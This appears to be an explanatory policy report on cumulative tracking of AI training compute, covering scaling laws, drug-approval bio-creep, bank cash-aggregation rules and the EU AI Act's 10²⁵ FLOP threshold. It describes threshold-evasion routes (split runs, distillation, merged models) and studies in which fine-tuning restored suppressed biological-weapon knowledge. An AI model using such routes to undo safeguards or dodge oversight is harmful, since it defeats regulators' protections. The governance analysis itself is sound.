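# Tracking the Cumulative Progress of AI Development to Catch Dangerous Capabilities

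## What does it mean to track an AI programme rather than judge each step?

Tracking the cumulative progress of AI development means keeping a running record of the computing power, data and modifications that go into a line of AI models, and basing safeguards on the total. The alternative is to examine each training run, update or purchase as it happens and decide whether it is large enough to matter on its own. Both approaches are meant to catch dangerous capabilities in time. These are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

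The running record covers an AI programme, which is all the connected work that one or more actors do to develop a line of models. One company may do all of this work, or several actors may contribute in turn, as when one firm publishes a model and another trains it further.

### How developers build a model and count its computing

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large set of numbers, the parameters, arranged in a certain structure. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the numbers. In pre-training, the first large run, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training is everything the developer does to improve the model after that, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller or more specialised dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which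 the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the good attempts.

Developers then deploy the model, which means that people outside the development team start to use it. They often keep releasing updated versions. A successor may start from fresh parameters or from the old ones, and it may be trained partly on text that the old model generated. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, observe that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. The boundary between one model and the next therefore depends partly on what developers call them, which is some reason to follow the programme.

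The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the NVIDIA A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running at that speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. Erben and colleagues derive a short formula from the way training works. When a model processes a token, each parameter costs about two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

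C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use and D the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and its developers trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A detailed count that allows for long texts comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵, only some 6 per cent more.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of the peak that they achieve in practice. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of that peak, a run of Llama's size would take about 67 days. The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across the 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues compared. That difference is tolerable for limits set in powers of ten, and the hardware method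 has the advantage that an outsider can use it without knowing anything about the model's design.

### The step rule and the cumulative rule

Take a programme at some fixed starting point, the baseline, and let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the additions made since then, in FLOP or any other unit. A step rule with limit L acts at step t if

x_t > L.

A cumulative rule with the same limit acts at the first step t for which

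x₁ + x₂ + … + x_t > L.

The definitions don't specify what it means to "act", which could be to require a report, a new evaluation or a halt. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that European law uses, and a developer trains a model in four successive rounds of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Each round is well below the limit, but the total passes it in the third round, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, and ends at 1.6 × 10²⁵.

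The difference is easier to overlook when each step is a percentage. Suppose a developer scores each version of a model for risk and may release any update that scores at most 5 per cent higher than its predecessor. Twenty updates of 4 per cent each would all pass, but the increases multiply, so the last version would score about 2.19 times as high as the original (1.04²⁰). (Adding the logarithms of the ratios between successive scores turns this into a sum, as in the definition.) A cumulative rule that allowed a rise of 50 per cent over the original would have blocked the eleventh update, which brought the score to 1.54 times the original.

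A stricter step rule only delays the problem, because it limits how much the score can rise in each update but not in total. With a limit of 2.5 per cent and updates of 2 per cent, the score reaches 2.2 times its original value at the fortieth update instead of the twentieth.

Drug regulators know this effect as bio-creep. Some trials test only whether a new drug is not much worse than the current one. If each newly approved drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the standard can fall even though every trial succeeds. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, applied the idea to medical AI. They simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic program, and scored each version on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients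 it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 0.05 worse on the other. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which measure fell. Every update therefore looked acceptable, but any two consecutive updates left both measures lower.

The original program had a specificity of 0.787 and a sensitivity of 0.788. After 200 rounds, these had fallen to 0.719 and 0.715 under a policy of comparing each update with the last approved version, and to 0.778 and 0.779 under a policy of comparing each update with the first version. Feng and colleagues deliberately built the decline into the simulation, so the figures demonstrate the mechanism but not how often it occurs in practice.

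Comparing each new version with the first also has a weakness, which appeared in a second simulation. This time the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. Comparison with the first version ended at 0.749 on both measures, against 0.801 for comparison with the last approved version, because a program that had risen well above its starting point could lose much of the gain and still beat the original. Feng and colleagues propose requiring a new version to be acceptable against *every* version approved before it. This rule ended at 0.799 in the second simulation and also prevented the decline in the first.

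The choice of baseline depends on what the rule tracks. A fixed starting point works for a running total of FLOP spent, because the total can only rise. Other quantities, such as the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, can rise or fall. The best version so far is a sensible baseline for these, because with a fixed starting point a developer could make a model much safer and later undo the whole improvement without breaking the rule.

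### What accumulates, and what may come of it

The computing power used, the changes made to the model, and the data held all build up in an AI programme, but they do not add up in the same way.

Computation is the easiest to total because every run is measured in the same unit, but someone still has to decide which operations belong to which model. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters and any that produces training material tied to the model's current state, but not abandoned experiments. If a developer merges two models built from the same base, they would count the base's computation once and add only the computation specific to each branch.

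Decisions about what to count can change the total enormously. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, so a total that excluded the search would leave out more than 99 per cent of the computing.

Changes to a model are better tracked as a history than as a total. One round of fine-tuning may make a model better at chemistry, the next may weaken its refusals, and a third may undo the second. The appropriate record is a model lineage, which lists the models a given model was derived from and the changes that produced it. Data is different because a developer can hold it for years before training on it. Two purchases may also contain many of the same documents, in which case adding up their sizes would overstate how much data the developer has.

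None of these is a capability. Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk in three steps. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in prediction), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Each relationship is loose. A small improvement in loss can come with a sudden jump in what a model can do, or at least an apparent jump, and the harm a capability causes also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. A cumulative rule can track inputs, such as FLOP, or the results of capability tests, such as the risk score in the example above. Inputs are easier to count, and developers can estimate them before training starts. Tests are closer to measuring what people fear, but they can't be run until there is a model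 to test.

### Evasion and drift

A cumulative rule is meant for two different situations. In the first, someone deliberately divides the work to stay under a limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, which means splitting or modifying computing jobs to avoid regulation. In the second, an honest developer compares each version with the one before and never notices how far the latest has moved from the first. The manufacturers Feng and colleagues discuss may be of this kind. They might submit inferior versions in good faith because they want a simpler or cheaper program, or because they repeatedly fit it too closely to its training data.

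A measure that helps in one situation may be useless in the other. The honest developer already has all the records and only needs to keep the original version and test new ones against it. Such testing doesn't help with an actor who hides the connection between its computing jobs, because an outsider must first discover that the jobs belong together, which Seferis and Fist think is probably feasible. Monitoring computing jobs for split runs would miss a model that drifts through many small updates, each openly declared and using little computing power.

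### The precedent in banking

Financial rules have long dealt with people who split transactions to stay under a limit. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If they looked at each deposit alone, a customer with $15,000 could avoid the report by making two deposits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* therefore requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000, either paid in or taken out, in one business day. The total covers all the bank's domestic branches, and deposits made at night, at a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses* (2012), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, gives the example of a person whose cash deposits in one day total $11,000,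 including $5,000 into a personal account. The bank must report them if it knows that the same person made them all.

This cumulative rule has a very short window, because the count resets every business day. A customer who pays in 9,000 dollars on each of five days deposits 45,000 dollars without triggering the aggregation. A separate provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) covers part of this gap by forbidding anyone to structure transactions to evade the reports, so intent matters there as well as the total. For businesses that receive cash, a parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) adds up related payments over twelve months. The bank also has to add up only the transactions it knows about. If two banks each take 9,000 dollars from the same customer on the same day, neither has anything to add up unless it learns of the other deposit.

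Applying the same idea to AI raises three questions: whether the steps add up to anything dangerous, whether anyone can measure the total, and whether the benefits of acting on it outweigh the drawbacks.

Cash deposits are easy to add up, since two deposits of 6,000 dollars make 12,000. Adding up the computing used to develop an AI model is harder. Heim and Koessler argued against including fine-tuning in the total, because the known statistical laws relate performance to pre-training compute, fine-tuning usually amounts to about 1 per cent of that compute, and measuring again after every round would burden many developers. The 1 per cent figure now looks out of date. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, put post-training at about 20 per cent of the compute budget of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and recommended counting it by default. The objections about statistical laws and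 the burden on developers are harder to dismiss.

A training programme is also harder to measure, because it can run for years across several cloud companies and owners, whereas a bank counts cash that crosses its own counters.

Even the banking rule is still disputed because of the work it causes. US senators introduced a bill in October 2025 to raise the limit from 10,000 to 30,000 dollars. Its supporters complain that the paperwork hides useful reports among useless ones, as Mondaq's *The "Streamline Act" Seeks To Raise Reporting Thresholds* reports. In September 2026 the Treasury Secretary told Congress that his department was working on increases, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Yet in the same month the department's own crime bureau renewed an order requiring money services businesses in parts of the southwest border region to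 report cash transactions of 1,000 dollars or more, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* explains. The right limit evidently depends on how much risk the authorities expect in a place and how much work reporting takes. Heim and Koessler similarly conclude that in AI regulation, cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Crossing a compute limit would lead to notification and closer testing, and any stricter duties would depend on the test results.

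## How closely does capability follow accumulated compute, fine-tuning and data?

A cumulative rule makes sense only if many small additions to an AI programme can do what one large addition does. Otherwise, a developer might make a hundred modest updates and end up with a model hardly more dangerous than the first, and nobody would need to add them up. The evidence for this assumption is good when researchers measure general ability within one kind of training, but it gets weaker as they move closer to the dangerous capabilities that worry regulators.

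### First training runs

Pre-training supplies the best evidence. Researchers have trained many models of different sizes and fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's loss to the compute, parameters and data behind it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, rely on the law from the Chinchilla study of 2022, in which loss falls roughly as

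loss ∝ C^(−0.15),

where C is training compute. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 29 per cent, and 14.4 per cent more compute cuts it by 2 per cent. (The full Chinchilla formula also has a constant that no amount of training removes, so the true reductions are somewhat smaller.)

This formula uses only the total compute. Suppose a developer follows a large run with ten more rounds of the same kind of training, each using 3 per cent of the original compute. Each round lowers the loss by less than half of one per cent. Pistillo and Villalobos put the ordinary variation in measured loss at about 1 per cent, so no single round would visibly improve the model. Together, the ten rounds lower the loss by 3.9 per cent, the same as one round using 30 per cent of the original compute.

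The example assumes that the later rounds are the same kind of training as the original run, which fine-tuning usually isn't. Fine-tuning tends to use narrower data, and Pistillo and Villalobos accept the common view that most of it adjusts a model's general abilities without adding much to them. But Heim and Koessler's objection that no scaling law covers post-training is now weaker, because researchers have begun to find such laws for reinforcement learning.

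### Reinforcement learning

The largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) training models to solve mathematics problems. At intervals they measured the pass rate R, which is the share of attempts that succeed on 1,000 problems they had kept out of the training. It followed an S-shaped curve:

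R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and its prediction for 100,000 GPU-hours closely matched the result.

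The shape of the curve is a good argument for adding up small steps. With B at 2, close to the value for their best recipe, spending a tenth of C_mid brings only 1 per cent of the possible gain, but ten such portions bring half of it. A reviewer who examined the first portion alone would have found next to nothing. (The curve is least trustworthy at the very beginning, since Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits to make them more stable.)

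The same study also shows why accumulated compute is a poor measure of ability. Once a model is near its ceiling, further compute adds almost nothing, and the ceiling depends on technical choices that require very little compute. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model overtook the main one with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

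Khatri and colleagues mostly tested their models on the kind of problem they had trained on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also tested other kinds. They trained a model from the Qwen family on mathematics for 200 steps, fitted curves to the results, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They did the same with a second copy that also trained on some coding problems. The forecasts were accurate in mathematics and less so in coding and planning. The copy trained only on mathematics kept improving at a steady rate, while the other began to level off. A curve with a ceiling and one without had fitted the first 200 steps about equally well, so the early results could not have shown which copy would level off.

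Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores on many unrelated tasks moved in opposite directions. More training can evidently reduce an ability, even though it increases the total FLOP.

The value of a step can also depend on the steps before it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, because testing many combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning on a leading language model would cost far too much. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games and then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve chess puzzles, trying 36 combinations in all. While a model was well short of its ceiling, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a fixed amount to its success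 rate:

R(C) = R_ref + B × log₁₀(C / C_ref),

where R_ref is the success rate at some reference amount of compute, C_ref. The increment B was larger for models that had seen more games, and it grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern when Shen and colleagues trained it on mathematical text.

Two programmes that use the same total compute can therefore reach different levels of capability, depending on how they divide it. For the chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total grew. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, so the percentages may not carry over to large ones. The finding that a stronger base model learns faster from the same additional training is more likely to carry over. It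 suggests that a round of further training deserves more attention when the base model is already powerful.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The answer affects when a dangerous ability first becomes detectable. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, the Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues used solved 3.8 per cent of problems at the first attempt before reinforcement learning, but 34 per cent when it had 1,024 attempts at each. Training raised these figures to 9.9 and 51 per cent. Much of the ability was therefore present before training and could be detected through repeated attempts. On other tasks, especially in mathematics, training often raised success at the first attempt while lowering the share of problems that the model could solve in 1,024 attempts. In chess, Shen and colleagues found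 that training on easy puzzles mainly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred, while on hard puzzles it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent.

### Fine-tuning towards a dangerous capability

Mathematics and chess are only stand-ins for dangerous capabilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to these capabilities by tracking models' knowledge related to biological weapons while fine-tuning them on it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data. For others, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which in the strictest version took out about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. To keep the amount of training equal, they repeated some of the remaining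 text.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses. The questions themselves are harmless, but people who know the answers are more likely to know dangerous things too. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They therefore also used a reduced set of 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

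The models trained on filtered data knew much less of the dangerous material than the ordinary model but did about as well on general tests. All of them were trained with the same number of tokens and the same FLOP. The difference in dangerous knowledge came entirely from a small part of the data, so a record of total compute or total data would not show it.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 scientific documents about those subjects. They made two passes through the collection, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. When developers had previously tried to suppress such knowledge after pre-training, attackers could typically restore it within a few hundred steps. The filtered models' scores stayed low through the end of the experiment. But when O'Brien and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models a passage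 containing the answer, every defence they tested failed.

The whole attack used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6ND, roughly 1/1,800 of the 2.3 × 10²² FLOP used for the original training. It took 17 hours on two chips. Compute hardly limits anyone at this scale, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. If they are right, tracking the specialised data an actor has gathered may be more informative than tracking its fine-tuning compute.

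Another of their experiments shows a problem with judging fine-tuning by its subject. They suppressed models' biological knowledge after pre-training, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the suppression quickly stopped working. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models, which had never learned the material. A harmless-looking update can therefore restore a dangerous ability that a safeguard has suppressed but not removed, and a developer would discover this only by testing for that ability afterwards.

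Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests. The resulting models still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its "High" level of capability in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss may be slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

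The company was assessing its own product, and the assessment contributed to the decision to release it. Another team might have got more out of the model, and the comparison is with 2025 models. Still, the result fits the other experiments. Further training can quickly recover what a base model already knows, but when the model lacks knowledge or general ability, progress is slower and seems to stop earlier.

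### What a compute total misses

The argument against relying on a running total of compute is that developers can raise capability in several ways that barely change the total. Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, reply that compute is only an initial filter for choosing which models to test. In a 2025 article, writers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research institute, are more critical of thresholds but accept much of this reply. They expect frontier capabilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute, so they think compute may still be useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny.

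The reply works well against the complaint that compute exaggerates risk, because the developer of a harmless model above the limit only has to submit a notification and run some tests. It works badly against most of the technical objections, which concern dangerous models that can stay below the limit, where nobody has to test them.

Post-training can greatly improve a model while adding little to its total training compute. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that various post-training improvements could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, while typically using less than 1 per cent of the original amount. Reasoning training has since become a much bigger example. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built its reasoning model o1 on GPT-4o, using less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions,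 GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent, though some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer. The shared base is a guess, but if it is right, a plain sum of training FLOP would have grown by less than 10 per cent.

If the base model is already over the limit, it will have been picked out for testing, and tests can reveal the improvement. Otherwise, the improvement may go unnoticed. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute, in one round or several combined. This would stop a developer from disguising a second large training run as a series of small ones. If Epoch AI's estimate is correct, the rule would not have counted the reasoning training in o1. Pistillo and Villalobos derived the 15 per cent from the pre-training law above, which is a poor guide to reasoning training because reasoning training improves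 capability so much more per FLOP.

Analysts don't always agree on how much compute further training adds, either. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason. Khatri and colleagues estimate that this took 3.75 per cent as much compute as pre-training, while Epoch AI estimates about 20 per cent. During this training, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent.

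In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student's own training takes less compute than its capability would suggest. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for distillation reducing training compute by up to about tenfold. That may be too high in general, because they infer it partly from how much smaller the students are, and a smaller student often performs worse than its teacher. In their plotted comparison at equal performance, distilled language models needed 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5.

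A record of the whole programme's compute accounts for distillation better than a limit on single models does. If one company trains both the teacher and the student, the total includes the teacher's compute, even if the company never releases the teacher. But if a developer pays to query a rival's model and trains on the answers, it gets some benefit from compute that its own total doesn't include. Only a record of where the training data came from would reveal this.

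Developers can also use more computing when a model is run instead of when it is trained, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and choose the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing on each answer usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP might then match one trained with 10²⁵. This would be prohibitively expensive for a company serving millions of customers, but someone with a single harmful project may need only a few good answers. Tools can also make a model more capable, as when a coding assistant gives it access to databases and other software. Training compute totals don't include any of these gains. Pistillo and Villalobos would have regulators take computing at the time of use into account, but a developer can't know in advance how much its users will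 use. Testing a model with ample computing and good tools is more practical, provided that testers can identify it by something other than its training compute.

The filter misses specialised models that need little compute. Shen and colleagues pre-trained their chess models with at most 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, about 150,000 times less than 10²⁵, and the models still learned to solve puzzles that many human players would find hard. Chess is harmless, but a narrow model for a dangerous task would also need little compute. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and would leave them partly to other kinds of regulation. That is reasonable, but it means that no compute total, cumulative or otherwise, covers these models.

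Some abilities seem to appear suddenly partly because of how they are tested. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, completes the task in 11 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent per step it completes 35 per cent, and at 95 per cent it completes 60 per cent. The completion rate rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Chess puzzles work this way, since one wrong move fails the whole puzzle. A tester who scored each step separately would see the improvement coming, although Heim and Koessler warn that finding the right gradual measure is hard.

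Defenders of a filter say sudden gains are manageable if the limit is low enough that testing begins before they occur. A developer that tests once and then keeps training could still miss them. The cumulative rule is clearly better than the step rule here, because enough small additions would trigger another test.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Better designs, data and training methods keep reducing the compute needed to train equally capable models. This progress in algorithmic efficiency gradually makes any fixed FLOP limit less effective, but its pace is disputed. Work from 2024 estimated an improvement of about a factor of 3 a year. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about 6, with a range from 1 to 50.

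The difference compounds quickly. If a capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will need 10²⁵ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, after three years. At a factor of 6, it will need 10²⁵ / 216, or about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about 7 million dollars in 2024, so the cost would fall to about 260,000 dollars at the slower rate and 32,000 at the faster one, even if chips got no cheaper. Epoch AI's range is wider still. At a factor of 1 nothing changes, while at 50 the requirement drops to 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single A100 chip running at full speed would complete in three days. Few people would expect the highest rate to last three years, but the range is so wide that it is hard to say where a limit should be by then.

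Cumulative rules have an extra difficulty because they add together computing from different years. Suppose a programme spends 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over three years in equal yearly amounts. The raw total is well under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. But if efficiency triples each year, the second year's computing is worth three times the first year's, and the third year's nine times, so the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ in first-year terms. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the total is 4.3 × 10²⁵. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date, corrects for this in principle. In practice, whoever chose the rate of efficiency growth would largely determine whether the programme had crossed the limit. A raw total with a limit that regulators revise every year or so is cruder but gives them less to argue about.

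Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually and for everyone, so it isn't a way to evade the rules, and regulators have time to adjust. That is persuasive if the purpose is to find the most advanced models of the day, which will probably still use the most compute, but less so if it is to catch a particular dangerous capability, since a model that can help with a biological weapon is just as harmful once it becomes cheap to train. The leading developers would probably reach such a capability first, and testing their models could give some years' warning before it became widely affordable. To keep catching it after that, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring in more small developers whose models are mostly harmless. Heim and Koessler recognise this conflict and list the growing burden on small developers among the reasons to raise the limit instead.

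## What do existing laws count together?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed cumulative rule for AI now in force. California and New York have adopted simpler ones, and a US federal order set a compute limit from 2023 until it was revoked in January 2025. All of these rules rely on total computing, and they differ most in whose computing they count.

### The European threshold

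The EU AI Act has a class for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), regulators presume that a model belongs to this class once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can contest the presumption but must supply the evidence. The European Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the class because of its capabilities or impact.

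Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, explains that the "cumulative" total covers activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply most of the detail. They don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

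The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force in July 2026. The changes reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) concern other parts of the Act. They postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems and ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

### Later work by the same provider

The European Commission defines a model broadly because developers keep changing and combining their models. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run. Any later work on it by the provider, or by others on the provider's behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether before or after release.

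Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later makes three updates of 10²⁴ each. The third update brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit, even though each update used only an eighth as much computing as the original run. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the limit, or of learning that it will. So that providers can do this, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training begins. Those who expect to stay below the limit should keep monitoring their computing for the rest of the model's life.

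This rule is cumulative and counts from the start of pre-training. It fits Recital 111 a little awkwardly, because the recital refers to improvements made before deployment, and a provider might argue that updates to a released model fall outside it. The recital probably does cover them, since each updated version is also trained before anyone uses it, but no court has ruled on this.

The baseline also limits what the rule can catch, because each new large pre-training run begins a new model and resets the count to zero. A company that trains a new model from scratch every year will therefore have a separate total for each model but no total for its AI programme as a whole.

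### What goes into the sum

The European Commission generally asks providers to count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. For synthetic data that the public can't access, this includes the computing used to generate examples the provider discarded. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find the best.

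Generating synthetic data can take a lot of computing. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. That is 8 per cent of the limit, even if the developer keeps only a few of the tokens. If the data is publicly accessible, none of this computing has to count, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

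Providers may leave out evaluations and tests that only diagnose the model, and exploratory experiments that affect the final model only through what staff learned from them. They may also leave out the training of reward models, which score another model's answers, and of the teacher models used in distillation.

The exclusion of teachers is the most important of these. If a company trains a teacher with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses it to produce a student with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the student's total includes the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student could stay below the limit even though the teacher would exceed it if the company put the teacher on the market.

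Erben and colleagues would likewise include by default any technique that feeds directly into the final model's parameters, because regulators can't predict which techniques developers will invent. They would also exempt providers from itemising small operations if together these make up less than 20 per cent of the total. Regulators could still ask for details of any technique that worried them.

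Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission's approach to synthetic data. They would leave out data that other developers could reuse, though they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. They argue that developers reject very different proportions of what they generate, and that auditors can't easily tell which model wrote a given text. UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, was made using 17 models, many of them with undisclosed compute. The Commission's exemption for public data covers UltraFeedback, but a company that buys private synthetic data may still not know how much compute was used to generate it.

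The two approaches can also give very different totals when a developer combines existing models. The European Commission counts the computing used to train all the combined parameters, and also counts the computing behind any older parameters a developer starts from. Erben and colleagues discuss ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, joined into a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. By default, they would count only the largest of the ten, giving 10²⁵, because combining models mostly pools abilities the models already have. The total appears to be 10²⁶ under the Commission's wording. Erben and colleagues concede that their method would let a developer hide computing by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's method prevents this but will often overstate the combined model's capabilities.

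The estimation method can decide whether a model passes the limit. The Commission lets providers choose their method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. Erben and colleagues would require two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data, and would use their geometric mean. If the estimates were 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.26 × 10²⁵, the mean would be about 1.06 × 10²⁵, just over the limit. Under the Commission's rule, a provider could report the lower figure and still be within the permitted error.

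### When someone else does the training

Different rules apply when the further training comes from a downstream modifier, an actor that changes a model someone else developed. The European Commission did not want every modifier to take on a provider's duties, so a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification is treated as a sign of such a change.

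The test uses a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, anyone whose modification meets the test takes on the duties of that class and must notify the Commission. In July 2025, the Commission expected few modifications to be large enough.

Suppose that a provider trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes its parameters. Four unrelated companies then modify it, each starting from the previous company's version and adding 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a third of the original compute (about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP). The table shows each addition as a percentage of the first model's compute and of the total compute behind the model that the company received. The last column adds up all the modifications so far.

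| Modifier | Total compute afterwards (FLOP) | Addition as share of first model | Addition as share of model received | All additions as share of first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| Third | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 17% | 75% |
| Fourth | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 14% | 100% |

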